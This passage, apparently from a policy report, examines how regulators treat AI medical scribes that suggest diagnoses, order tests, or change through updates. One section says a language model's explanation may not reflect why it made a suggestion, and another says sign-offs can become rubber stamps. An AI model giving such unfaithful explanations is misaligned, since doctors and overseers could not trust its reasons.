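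Checking advice also requires medical knowledge that checking a note may not. A doctor can verify that the patient takes ibuprofen every day just by remembering what she said or replaying the recording. To verify that ibuprofen might explain her tiredness, the doctor needs medical knowledge and has to consider what else could be wrong. Good results on one task would not prove that doctors do the other well. When a scribe puts both kinds of statement in the same draft, a doctor reading for transcription errors may approve the suggestion because it matches the conversation.

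### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The American exemption also assumes that the software can show the basis for its advice. The Australian sore throat program can do this easily because it adds up points under a published rule. The list of points is both the explanation and the calculation, so anyone can check the score by repeating the sum.

A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the explanation may not give the real reason for a suggestion. If a doctor asks why the scribe suggested a bleed, it might list the patient's daily ibuprofen and tiredness. Both facts are true, and they are medically sound reasons to suspect a bleed. But the model might have suggested it for some other reason, such as a phrase in the template, and the doctor cannot tell by reading the explanation.

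A maker can partly test this by removing the ibuprofen from the transcript and running the software again. If the scribe still suggests a bleed with the same confidence, the ibuprofen was probably not the main reason. The maker can also change a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which the patient mentioned her symptoms, and see whether the suggestion changes. These tests cannot reveal everything that happens inside the model, but they are better evidence than a plausible-sounding explanation.

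A doctor may not need to know the model's real reasons when deciding about an individual patient. If the doctor can confirm the ibuprofen in the transcript and the bleeding risk in a reliable guideline, the suggestion deserves attention however the software arrived at it. The real reasons matter more for judging whether to trust the tool next time and for noticing what it left out. For example, the doctor could not learn from an explanation of the bleeding risk that the model ignored a thyroid result in the patient's record.

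In its guidance, the FDA asks for sources and patient facts that a doctor can verify. It also says that doctors benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient, but it doesn't separate the two needs. A scribe built on a language model can meet the first with quotations and links. Its maker should be much more careful about claiming to meet the second, because a fluent explanation could satisfy a doctor without describing how the software reached its advice.

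## When the tool acts: orders, prescriptions and autonomy

The rules on decision support assume that a doctor reads the software's advice and then decides what to do. A tool acts when it changes something outside the draft without a further human decision. Placing an order is the obvious case, but saving a note in the patient's record also counts, because others can then read the note and rely on it.

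The decision has to be about the specific step. A doctor who switched on automatic ordering in March has not decided whether a particular patient should have the blood test the software orders in June.

### Four ways to handle an order

For the tired patient, version 5 of the scribe picks extra tests, such as iron levels, and sends the orders to the laboratory. The scribe's maker could give the doctor more or less control over sending them.

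| Arrangement | How it works | If the doctor does nothing | What the doctor can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature first | The tool prepares the order and waits | No test takes place | Everything |
| Objection window | The tool sends the order after a set time unless the doctor stops it | The order goes out | Everything, until the time runs out |
| Later review | The tool sends the order at once and the doctor reads it afterwards | The order goes out | Whatever has not happened yet |
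| No review | The tool sends the order and nobody looks at it | The order goes out | Nothing, except by chance |

Only the signature-first design stops the tool from acting. With this design, version 5 does the same as version 4 but also fills in the form. It recommends the iron test, and the doctor decides whether to order it.

An objection window can look almost the same on screen as a request for approval, but the order goes out unless the doctor cancels it. If the doctor has ten minutes to cancel and spends them with the next patient, the order goes out and the log shows no objection. The log would look the same if the doctor had read the order and agreed, so the lack of an objection is poor evidence that anyone made a decision.

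The window can still prevent delayed or missed tests. Unsigned orders can sit in a queue for days, and a patient whose doctor forgets to sign may never have the test. If the test is cheap and safe and the delay could be harmful, sending the order by default may be the better choice.

The faster an action takes effect, the less a later review can achieve. The tired patient might not have her blood taken until the next morning, so a doctor who reads the day's orders at six o'clock can cancel hers in time. If the tool has also texted her that she may be bleeding internally, the doctor can only send a correction. A hospital that reviews all automated actions within 24 hours therefore protects patients well against some mistakes and hardly at all against others.

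In practice, even when a doctor must sign each order before it takes effect, automation bias can mean the order gets almost no review. The main difference from having no review is that the doctor's name is on the order, so the doctor may have to answer for a choice that nobody really made.

### The scribe that orders tests by itself

In example 8 of its July 2026 guidance, the MHRA describes an AI scribe that finalises its transcripts and saves them to the patient's record without a clinician's review. It also analyses each transcript, works out which follow-up tests are necessary and orders them "without clinician input or confirmation". The MHRA considers it a medical device because its maker intends it to make judgements and take actions that a clinical professional would otherwise take or oversee.

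Saving notes and placing orders without review is more dangerous when a tool does both. Suppose a patient says she used to take ibuprofen every day, and the tool drops the words "used to". It saves the error in her record and orders an iron test based on it. If another doctor later checks why she had the test, the record will appear to justify it. A doctor who checked the transcript first could have caught the error before it affected the record or the order.

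Example 8 is an easy case, since the product both chooses the tests and orders them. The guidance is less helpful about a tool that does only one of these things without review. A scribe might, for example, detect a doctor's request for a blood count and send the order straight to the laboratory. It has recommended nothing, and its maker could compare it to a secretary who posts a form. But no clinician checks the order before it is sent, whereas a clinician reviews and confirms the output of the order-set tool that the MHRA leaves unregulated. If the doctor said "we won't bother with a blood count" and the scribe missed the word "won't", the patient would have a test that her doctor had ruled out.

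A scribe that saves its own notes but orders nothing raises the same difficulty. A clinician reviews the output in all of the agency's unregulated examples, but the British definition of a medical device doesn't mention review. A maker could reasonably argue that a note remains a clerical document whether or not anyone checks it. That may be legally sound, but an unchecked note lacks the safeguard that made it seem acceptable to leave scribes unregulated.

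The MHRA does not assign example 8 a risk class. If the maker claims the product can do a clinician's diagnostic work, Rule 10 puts it in class IIa. A maker that promoted it for handling routine orders might argue for class I. Neither Rule 10 nor Rule 12 mentions review by a clinician, so removing the doctor's signature would not obviously move a device into a higher class.

### What "supervised" can mean

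Companies and health services often describe future tools in words that fit several of these arrangements. Heidi Health says its scribe will take "supervised action", and NHS England expects later scribes to help order medicines and tests. A supervising doctor might sign every order, have a few minutes to object, or read a list of completed orders at the end of the week.

A buyer can find out which of these a maker means by asking what the software does when nobody responds. The answer may differ between functions of the same product. A hospital might sensibly require a signature for prescriptions but let the tool send appointment reminders by itself. Information Age reported in 2025 that some systems could already make follow-up phone calls, which need particular care. A reminder about a blood test is harmless, but if the patient mentions during the call that she has vomited blood, the software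 has to respond immediately without a doctor on the line.

### The FDA's two axes

The FDA has asked for advice on how to treat tools that act. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, invited comments until 19 October. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

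Binding rules, if they come at all, are probably some way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the FDA's decisions on individual products set the precedents.

At the centre of the paper is a grid for judging risk. One axis shows how independently a function operates, and the other shows how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis:

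- **Informational, non-directive.** The software gives information, such as a patient's risk of a future heart attack or similar event.
- **Informational, action-directing.** It pushes someone towards a step, for example with a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- **Action-taking, supervised.** It takes a step, such as prescribing a drug, under a health professional's supervision.
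- **Action-taking, fully autonomous.** It takes the step alone.

A function can act alone without falling in the most dangerous corner of the grid. Crowell & Moring explain that software that independently prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than software that independently ordered clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Information can also be risky. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high on the grid, while advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low.

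Version 5 would sit at the autonomous end of the first axis but fairly low on the second, at least for the iron test. An unnecessary blood test costs money and may lead to more tests, but it rarely does serious harm. The tool would move higher on the second axis if it could also cancel tests, or if doctors came to assume it would order anything important. The tired patient's thyroid problem might then go undiagnosed because the software never ordered a thyroid test.

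Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert at the law firm behind FDA Law Blog, compares the grid with ISO 14971, an international standard for device risk that combines the probability of harm with its severity. She reasons in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) that more autonomous software gets less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. This holds only if the overseers catch mistakes. A tool that needs a signature from a doctor who never reads the orders would score better on the grid than version 5, but patients would be little safer.

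The "supervised" position is ambiguous in the same way as Heidi's phrase, since it could cover a signature, an objection window or a later review. Separating these three would help if the FDA develops the grid further.

### When information becomes direction

The line between informing and directing will matter to many products that never place an order. The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even without words such as "recommend", "should" or "consider".

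In the tired patient's case, a general statement that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding is mostly information. The output "Daily ibuprofen, tiredness, iron levels not yet requested" isn't phrased as a recommendation, but a doctor who reads it will understand what to do next. A maker therefore couldn't make the output non-directive just by removing the verbs.

In the FDA's view, adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive if it otherwise tells the patient what to do. The MHRA is also wary of disclaimers, but it is deciding whether a product is a device, while the FDA is judging how risky a device is.

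A chat can begin with information and end with an instruction. A doctor might ask a scribe's chat box what could explain the patient's tiredness, then which cause is most likely, and finally which test to order. Testing each question separately would miss this gradual shift. Crowell & Moring report that the agency is considering how to assess risk across realistic conversations.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the risk of an output may also depend on whether it goes to a patient or a professional, and to a generalist or a specialist. A suggestion about iron levels might be safe to show to a stomach specialist, who can see at once if it is wrong, but riskier to show to a junior doctor who cannot.

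The grid does not determine whether a product is a medical device. Covington regard this as an important gap, along with the lack of any link between the grid and the three American device classes. The grid does not apply to a decision support function that meets Congress's four criteria, however directive that function is.

### Testing software as if it were a clinician

The FDA is considering an approach to generative AI similar to the way doctors are assessed, because nobody can test every question a user might type or every answer the software might give. Doctors qualify without facing every case they might meet, but they sit exams, work under supervision and continue to be assessed.

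The first part would be benchmarking, which means running the software through standard tests before it reaches patients. Innolitics list ten elements, which cover safety, clinical skill, performance across different conditions and patients, and the ability to carry out tasks. A maker would use only the elements that suited its product. Version 5 would face some demanding ones:

| Element | What it could mean for version 5 |
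|---|---|
| Recognising danger | If the patient says she has vomited blood, the tool alerts someone instead of ordering a routine iron test |
| Gathering and analysing information | It does not settle on a bleed before considering other causes of tiredness |
| Reliability | It orders the same tests if she mentions her symptoms in a different order |
| Carrying out tasks | It notices if the laboratory's system rejects the order |

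The last of these has no real equivalent for software that only gives advice. If the tool records a test as ordered when the request has failed, the doctor and patient may both wait for a result that will never arrive. The same element covers planning within safe limits and stopping for a human check before an irreversible action. Under that standard, version 5 might be allowed to order a blood test on its own but need a person's approval before sending the patient a message.

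The agency would want tests of the finished product, including its instructions, filters and screen, not just the language model inside it. That makes sense for scribes because their role depends heavily on the software around the model.

The second part, clinical confirmation, would check whether good test results carry over to real or realistic care. Methods range from running the software on old patient data to a full clinical study, which the FDA does not expect in every case. One method, shadow deployment, would suit version 5 well at an early stage. The tool would process real consultations and produce orders, but the orders would go to researchers rather than the laboratory, so the researchers could compare them with what the doctors ordered.

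A shadow test would not show whether doctors became less careful once the tool started ordering for them. Wilson Sonsini report that the FDA recognises part of this problem, since it says that it may sometimes be right to measure how the doctor and the software perform together. The agency also asks whether to compare a device with the care patients would otherwise receive. For the tired patient, that care might come from a doctor who orders a blood count and forgets about the ibuprofen.

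The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to companies that would benefit, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch covers only one version of the software and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz is more doubtful that it will happen, because the FDA has suggested the same trade-off for other devices but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to accept it.

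The tradeoff looks reasonable for actions that are easy to reverse and unlikely to do much harm. It is much less attractive for clot-dissolving drugs, because monitoring would detect a mistake only after a patient had received them.

### Agents that may or may not be devices

The FDA devotes a separate part of the paper to agents, which are AI systems that carry out steps in other software. It accepts that many health care agents may not be medical devices. Hall Render lists care coordination, clinical documentation, patient outreach and workflow support as uses that may fall outside the FDA's authority. An agent could be a device if it controls another medical device or takes "clinically significant action".

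An iron test that the software chose would probably count as clinically significant, since the paper treats starting a set of clinical orders as a form of action. The blood count that the doctor requested aloud is less clear, because sending it could be ordinary workflow support. The MHRA's examples leave much the same uncertainty in Britain.

For agents that are devices, the agency asks how their independence, their use of other software, human oversight and the chain of connected actions should affect the standard they have to meet. Covington observes that the agency does not propose a distinct framework for them. The question about chains is important because errors accumulate. If a tool goes through five steps, from transcribing the consultation to booking a follow-up appointment, and gets each right 98% of the time, it will complete the whole chain correctly in only about 90% of cases,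 assuming the errors are independent. A doctor's check halfway through could stop an early mistake from affecting later steps.

Makers can limit the risk by not letting the language model make the decision. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. In such a design, the model talks to the patient, but set rules determine what happens next. A scribe could work in a similar way, with the model extracting "tired" and "daily ibuprofen" from the conversation and a protocol written by doctors determining whether those facts justify an iron test. The model could still misinterpret the patient, but it could not invent a new reason for ordering something.

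MedTech Dive, a trade publication, does not seem to count UpDoc as a regulated use of generative AI. It wrote that no medical device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way. The two accounts are compatible if UpDoc has clearance but is not yet on sale, or if the publication excludes products whose decisions follow fixed rules.

### Replies to the FDA

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and technology firms all responded.

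The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, broadly supports the grid. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it calls the two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance". But it says companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a product on either axis, and asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It agrees that "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive, but says the FDA has not explained what would make an output non-directive.

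The Chamber also worries that if a small difference in how the FDA describes a product leads to a much heavier burden, makers may design products to avoid the stricter rules instead of reducing the risk. For example, the maker of a tool that places orders could have it classed as "supervised" instead of "fully autonomous" by adding an approval button that doctors press without reading anything. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, which would weaken that incentive but not remove it.

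It also questions the comparison with clinicians. It argues that makers should test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, rather than claim that a product has general "competency". The objection to that word is fair, because a doctor who passes an exam has many abilities that the exam does not test, and software may not. In practice the two approaches could look similar, since the FDA would choose tests to suit each product's intended use.

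The FDA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce disagree about patient-facing tools. The FDA suggests that these tools may carry more risk because patients often cannot tell when an output is wrong. The Chamber opposes presuming this and would consider the whole path from the output to the medical decision, including the qualifications of anyone who reviews the output. That is a better test than the user's identity alone, provided that regulators also ask whether the reviewer has enough time to review the output properly. The Chamber's members include device makers and AI model developers, who would benefit from lighter rules, but also health systems that have to use these products.

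Doctors' organisations have concentrated on responsibility. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, an aim that almost any respondent could share. Its separate statement, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, distinguishes AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine. A scribe that prepares orders for signature is a tool in this sense, but it is much harder to classify a scribe that chooses and orders tests that way.

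Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. Providers have an obvious interest in shifting responsibility to developers, but their argument becomes stronger as the software becomes more independent. A doctor who signs an order has had the chance to refuse it. When a tool orders a test without review, the doctor may not know that the order exists, while the maker designed that behaviour and the hospital switched it on.

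*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that on 29 October the AMA published a framework for how different parties should share responsibility for AI's decisions, actions and failures. Hospitals will need to settle who is responsible for what before they turn on automatic ordering, because afterwards each party will have a reason to blame another.

### Utah's staged permission

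Utah has openly given AI systems the authority to prescribe, in stages. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that a state-approved pilot of Nolla Health's software began on 5 October 2026. The software can issue new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor, but only from a short list of topical treatments. The company says this is a first in the United States.

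Doctors' control over the software loosens as more patients use it:

| Patients | What the doctor does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Signature first |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards | Later review |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | No review for most patients |

The state already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines that treat chronic conditions. A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician chose, so in one respect it is a smaller step than a new prescription. But it may not be safer, because a patient's kidney function or other medicines can change between renewals, and tablets for a chronic condition can do more harm than an acne cream.

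Acne is a sensible place to begin because a poor choice of cream would usually have limited consequences, even though Nolla's software would be close to fully autonomous on the FDA's grid by the third stage. Patients can also stop using a cream if a doctor objects the next day, so later review is more useful than it would be for a single dose of a dangerous drug.

The thresholds reveal common mistakes better than rare ones. Software that made a serious error with 3% of patients would have only about a 5% chance of getting through the first 100 without one. If it made such an error with one patient in 1,000, it would have about a 61% chance of getting through all 500. These figures hold only if the reviewing doctors recognise every serious error, so the real chance of missing one is higher. After the 500th patient, the weekly sample will probably reveal a general decline in quality but could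 easily miss a rare and serious mistake, so patients need a simple way to report problems.

Reaching a certain number of patients does not by itself prove that the software is safe. The stages protect patients only if bad results in one stage delay the next. Federal law, not Utah's permission, determines whether the software is a medical device.

Even so, the arrangement has an advantage over the way a scribe might gain the same powers, because anyone can see which treatments Nolla's software may prescribe and when a doctor stops approving each one. If doctors using a scribe gradually stop reading the orders they sign, their practice could end up with just as little review, without anyone having chosen it or knowing when it happened.

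## When an update turns a product into a medical device

A maker can change an AI scribe overnight in every clinic that uses it. But the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

Three kinds of change cause different problems, partly because different people are in a position to notice them.

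| Change | Who has to notice | What the maker has to do | What happens if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregulated product gains a medical function | The maker, with buyers and clinicians as a backstop | Withhold the function, remove it, or comply with device law | The maker supplies an unregistered device |
| An approved device gains a new function | The maker, which judges how significant the change is | Seek authorisation for a significant change, unless an approved plan covers it | Patients receive a version that no regulator has assessed, possibly unlawfully |
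| The language model changes but the stated functions do not | The maker, if the model's developer tells it or its own tests reveal the change | For a device, test the product again and judge the significance of the change; for other products, device law requires nothing | The output may get worse, or start to include advice, without any visible new feature |

### A note-taker gains a medical function

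In its guidance on scribes, the MHRA says makers should assess whether device law applies "with every change of their product". That includes changes too small to announce as a feature. For example, an engineer might add a "Next steps" heading to make notes tidier, and the model might fill it in even when the doctor proposed no next steps. Anyone who edits instructions or templates therefore needs to check whether the output can now include clinical suggestions that did not come from the consultation.

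The TGA uses firmer language but sets a looser timetable. It says developers "must regularly assess" whether changes affect a product's purpose. When it surveyed scribe suppliers, it also told them that, whatever its review found, they had to consider every new feature and apply for registration before supplying a medical one. A company that reviewed its updates only once a quarter could therefore break the law for weeks before noticing.

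If an update gives a scribe a medical function, the TGA offers the developer three options:

- stop supplying the product until it is in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods
- remove the function
- establish that the product meets the exemption for decision support software.

Removing the function is probably the least disruptive option, since the scribe can keep writing notes. The exemption will help few developers as long as the TGA regards AI-enabled decision support as ineligible. A developer that keeps supplying an unregistered device without an exemption breaches the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989.

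In Britain, a maker whose update made its scribe suggest diagnoses would probably need an approved body's certificate before releasing it.

The TGA also asks health professionals to check whether updates have changed a product's purpose, and to report suspected breaches with screenshots. Doctors can recognise such a change only if they know what the product did before. For example, a GP who joins a practice in June will probably assume that a heading added in May was always there.

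### Changing an approved device

Most AI-enabled devices in the US are in class II, the moderate-risk class, and generally reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new clearance if a later change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if the intended use changes in a major way. The maker is the first to judge whether a change needs clearance, and it documents smaller changes in its own quality records. If it wrongly treats a significant change as a small one, it is selling a version that the FDA has not cleared.

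Frequent updates make this process slow and expensive. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* describes the alternative, a predetermined change control plan. The plan sets out the significant changes the maker expects to make to its device, their limits and how it will test them. The regulator reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission for each one.

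According to Covington, the first American predetermined change control plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that makers should also tell users about updates, monitor how the device performs in practice, and plan how to return to an earlier version.

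Suppose the FDA has cleared a scribe that suggests causes of tiredness in adults. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the software on more adult consultations, provided the new version performs at least as well on a fixed set of 1,000 adult cases. A version that passes can go on sale without another submission. The maker then decides to offer the scribe for children.

The adult test provides little evidence about whether that would be safe for children. Iron deficiency in toddlers often comes from drinking too much cow's milk, and daily ibuprofen would be an unusual cause. Adding children's cases to the test would not solve the legal problem, because the FDA judged the scribe's benefits and risks for adults, and the plan only lets the maker improve the product within that judgement. If a plan could add children, the maker could sell what is in effect a new product without the FDA having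 reviewed the evidence for it.

British experts discussed the same boundary on 11 February 2026 in a workshop run by the AI Airlock, an MHRA programme that tests how AI medical devices fit current rules. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* summarises the participants' views, which are not the agency's policy. They recognised that these plans cannot cover changes to a device's intended purpose or risk class, and agreed that moving from adults to children would probably need reassessment.

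Other cases were less clear, including Eye2Gene, which analyses retinal scans together with genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases. Its developers expect to add genes as scientists learn more. Participants debated whether each addition would change the product's intended use or could go into a plan. They agreed that a gene would need reassessment if the original plan did not specify it or if it lacked adequate evidence.

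Whether an update looks like a change of purpose depends largely on how broadly the maker first described the product. If a device is for "all patients", extending it to a new group may not look like a change, even if the maker never tested it on that group. A regulator that accepts such a broad description makes it easier for the maker to expand the product later without asking.

Participants also worried about small changes that add up. A scribe might first show its suggestions in a side panel, then put them in the draft note, and later tick them by default. Each update might be minor, but together they would make the doctor much less likely to decide independently. The workshop suggested tracking the combined effect against set measures and deciding in advance when it should trigger a reassessment. That seems necessary for any plan that covers a scribe, because comparing each version only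 with the one before would miss this kind of creep.

Change control plans are not yet established in British law. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) notes that the provisions in a draft statutory instrument would apply only to products that an approved body oversees. They would not cover class I devices, whose makers would still decide for themselves whether a change was significant.

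### Replacing the model

A scribe can also change even when its maker has added nothing. Most scribes rely on a language model from another company, which may update or retire the model. Makers sometimes choose to switch models, as Alberta's health service did when it moved its scribe mainly to Claude.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper covers updates that come from the model's developer as well as changes the device maker starts itself. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the responses the agency is considering, which range from having the maker document the change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before the maker puts the change into use. A change control plan could cover some of the cases in between.

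The device maker remains responsible for evaluating the finished product, even if it does not control the model. Covington reports that the FDA asks how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect updates. A contract might require the model's developer to give 60 days' notice and keep the old version available during that time. Innolitics recommends negotiating both protections, and has also proposed running a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes. A small scribe company may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large AI developer, so it would depend more on its own tests.

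The FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary file in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information, including commitments to notify customers about updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications if the developer agreed. The agency acknowledges that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

Even good notification would not cover every change in performance. Lenz points out that American quality rules require new checks after a design change, but a generative AI product's performance can drift without any distinct modification.

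NHS England designed a test for changing the model in Safe Summarisation, its tool for summarising a patient's hospital notes. The team planned to replace Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compare the results on two weeks of synthetic notes. To look for omissions, clinicians wrote questions that a good summary should answer, such as whether a patient regularly takes painkillers. A language model would answer each question twice, once from the full notes and once from the summary. If only the notes contained the answer, the summary would score zero for that question.

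This method suits scribes well because it can catch missing facts as well as invented ones. To pass, the new model had to do better on completeness and on keeping to the source, and not significantly worse on any other measure. A light clinical review also had to find no safety concerns. "Not significantly worse" would be a weak standard by itself, since a small test can easily miss a real decline. NHS England concluded that automated measures can detect change but need calibration and clinical judgement.

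NHS England and the February workshop differ on whether a change control plan should cover a new model. NHS England's plan would allow model replacement, with tests to control the risk. Workshop participants thought that small changes to a tool's instructions might fit within a plan, but that switching to a different model version usually would not. Their caution is understandable, because a new model can interpret ambiguous instructions differently or take more initiative. But makers cannot keep using a retired model, so requiring a full reassessment before every replacement could leave them with no approved version to run.

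For a scribe outside device law, replacing the model triggers no such reassessment. Suppose the old model wrote "tired, takes ibuprofen daily" and the new one writes "tired, possibly due to ibuprofen". The scribe now suggests a cause, although its maker has not changed the instructions or the website. The MHRA does not consider that unintended outputs inherently create a new purpose, so the product could legally remain a note-taker. The maker would still need to test for this change, since users would have little reason to expect it.

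### Detecting a change of scope

The AI Airlock held another workshop on 5 February 2026, about products whose purpose might expand. The programme's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and worked with seven AI technologies, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The workshop used two of them as cases. Participants included clinicians, companies, patient representatives and NHS England staff. The MHRA published their proposals in *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is explicitly not a statement of its policy.

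**Numan** is a digital healthcare provider whose AI health coach, Nu, gives patients in its weight loss programme general advice on diet, exercise and habits. The company regards Nu as a wellness product, but it was considering personal explanations of blood test results. It presented four possible stages:

1. General lifestyle advice.
2. Advice that uses personal information about diet, sleep, activity or weight.
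3. Support based on blood results that a clinician has reviewed.
4. Advice that combines those results with a memory of earlier conversations.

Participants found the first stages easier to defend as wellness and became much more doubtful once blood results were involved. They discussed the difference between telling someone their iron is low and telling them they are anaemic, but found no precise line between the two. Even "low iron" becomes more medical if the coach then recommends iron supplements. The coach may also lack information about a condition that changes what counts as a normal result for that patient.

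Some participants' views are hard to reconcile with the MHRA's guidance. They thought that "You may have this disease" was not medical advice, because it leaves the decision to the user, but that "You have this disease" would probably make the software a device. The MHRA's examples of regulated scribes include products that only suggest diagnoses. The agency also says that an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis when the user is a member of the public. A maker that relied on the word "may" to stay outside device law would be taking a serious risk.

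The maker of TORTUS, a scribe, had declared it a class I device. The company wanted to know when its product would move from documentation to decision support. The workshop took place before the MHRA's July guidance, under which device law does not cover scribes that only draft documents.

Participants in the Airlock discussions suggested several signs that a product's scope might be expanding:

- **Descriptions:** verbs such as "assess", "estimate" or "screen" in the statement of purpose, or a name like "Clinical Companion".
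- **Outputs:** predicted risks, or changes to a dose or treatment.
- **User reports:** customer reviews, or concerns from clinicians, whom participants compared to "smoke detectors".
- **Review time:** how long doctors spend checking and editing a note.

Descriptions are the easiest of these to check, but a maker can change them without changing the software. Participants warned that single words do not establish a purpose and, according to Numan's report, found sample outputs more useful than precise wording. Shorter review times are also ambiguous, since they may just reflect better drafts.

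TORTUS tried to measure what it called scope drift. Its software split each note into short pieces and checked whether the transcript or anything the doctor had typed supported each one. It then used a language model to flag unsupported pieces that could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. In 580 real consultations, 39% of notes contained at least one flagged piece when the company's two safeguards were off, and 20% did when both were on.

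The 39% figure is not the share of notes in which the scribe recommended something. One of the company's examples includes a false statement that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos. That could mislead a later doctor, but it is an invented fact rather than a suggested diagnosis. TORTUS concluded that such errors could move its product into "Class IIa functional territory", which goes further than the MHRA's view of unintended outputs. The company also tested its own product with an AI judge, and it has an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

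The measure could still be useful as a warning. If the share of affected notes jumped from 20% to 35% after a model update, the maker would have a reason to investigate, whatever the cause. TORTUS built a way to run different versions on real consultations in the background without storing patients' data, so it could compare them before doctors saw the new version. Its measure would miss omissions, though, which are easier to find using NHS England's questions.

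### Products with no duty to monitor

The workshop report identifies a gap in British law. Post-market monitoring duties apply only to medical devices, so the maker of an ordinary note-taker has no duty under device law to look for signs that its product has become one. If the maker misses the change, it may not realise that the duty has begun. Britain recently strengthened the monitoring rules for devices, which widens the difference between the monitoring duties of device makers and those of other makers.

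A hospital could adopt a scribe as an unregulated note-taker, and an update six months later could add a "Next steps" heading. The maker may see this as a formatting change, and doctors may welcome it. The MHRA would have no registration to compare with the new version and no monitoring reports. It might learn about the heading only from a complaint or after a patient was harmed.

Registering a product in class I would only partly close the gap. The maker would have to monitor the product, but TORTUS points out that no approved body checks how well class I makers do this.

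Participants proposed that makers of products close to the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a medical device and how the maker prevents its functions from expanding. A dated statement would give buyers a record of what the product did when they chose it, which they often lack. They could compare later versions of the product against the statement or make it part of the contract.

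The MHRA would not enforce these statements, because the products are not devices. A careless maker could publish one and never update it, and buyers might mistake it for official approval. Participants saw a similar danger with class I registration, which they said companies could present as a mark of quality. A statement would be more useful if it included sample outputs and the date of the maker's last check.

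They also recommended technical limits, such as blocking diagnostic answers in tools that are not for clinical use. But users may find a restricted product less attractive and turn to a general chatbot that answers the same question. To prevent this, the participants proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether. That would be very hard to achieve, and it would remove general health information that many people find useful.

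A more practical proposal was a system for reporting products that people use outside their intended purpose, much as security researchers report software flaws. A doctor who noticed unexpected diagnoses in a scribe's notes could send an example, and reports from several hospitals would suggest a pattern. The MHRA could then investigate whether the scribe had become a medical device, even if its maker had never raised the question.

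## The same expansion in billing, meetings and coding

Makers have also added consequential functions to billing software, meeting assistants and coding tools. Medical device regulators are not responsible for any of these, so either another body decides whether a tool has gone too far or nobody does.

A tool's capability, permissions and purpose can each change as it grows. Its capability is what the underlying model can do, its permissions are what the tool can read, change or send, and its purpose is what the maker sells it for. For example, the language model inside an AI scribe could probably rank job applicants, but the scribe has no access to job applications and nobody sells it for hiring.

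### Scribes that suggest billing codes

American doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels, depending on how complex their decisions were or how long the visit took. Higher levels pay more. Advisory Board (2026), a health care research firm, notes that AI scribes often suggest codes doctors might not have included on their own. Unlike the clinical codes in the MHRA's guidance, these codes affect what someone pays.

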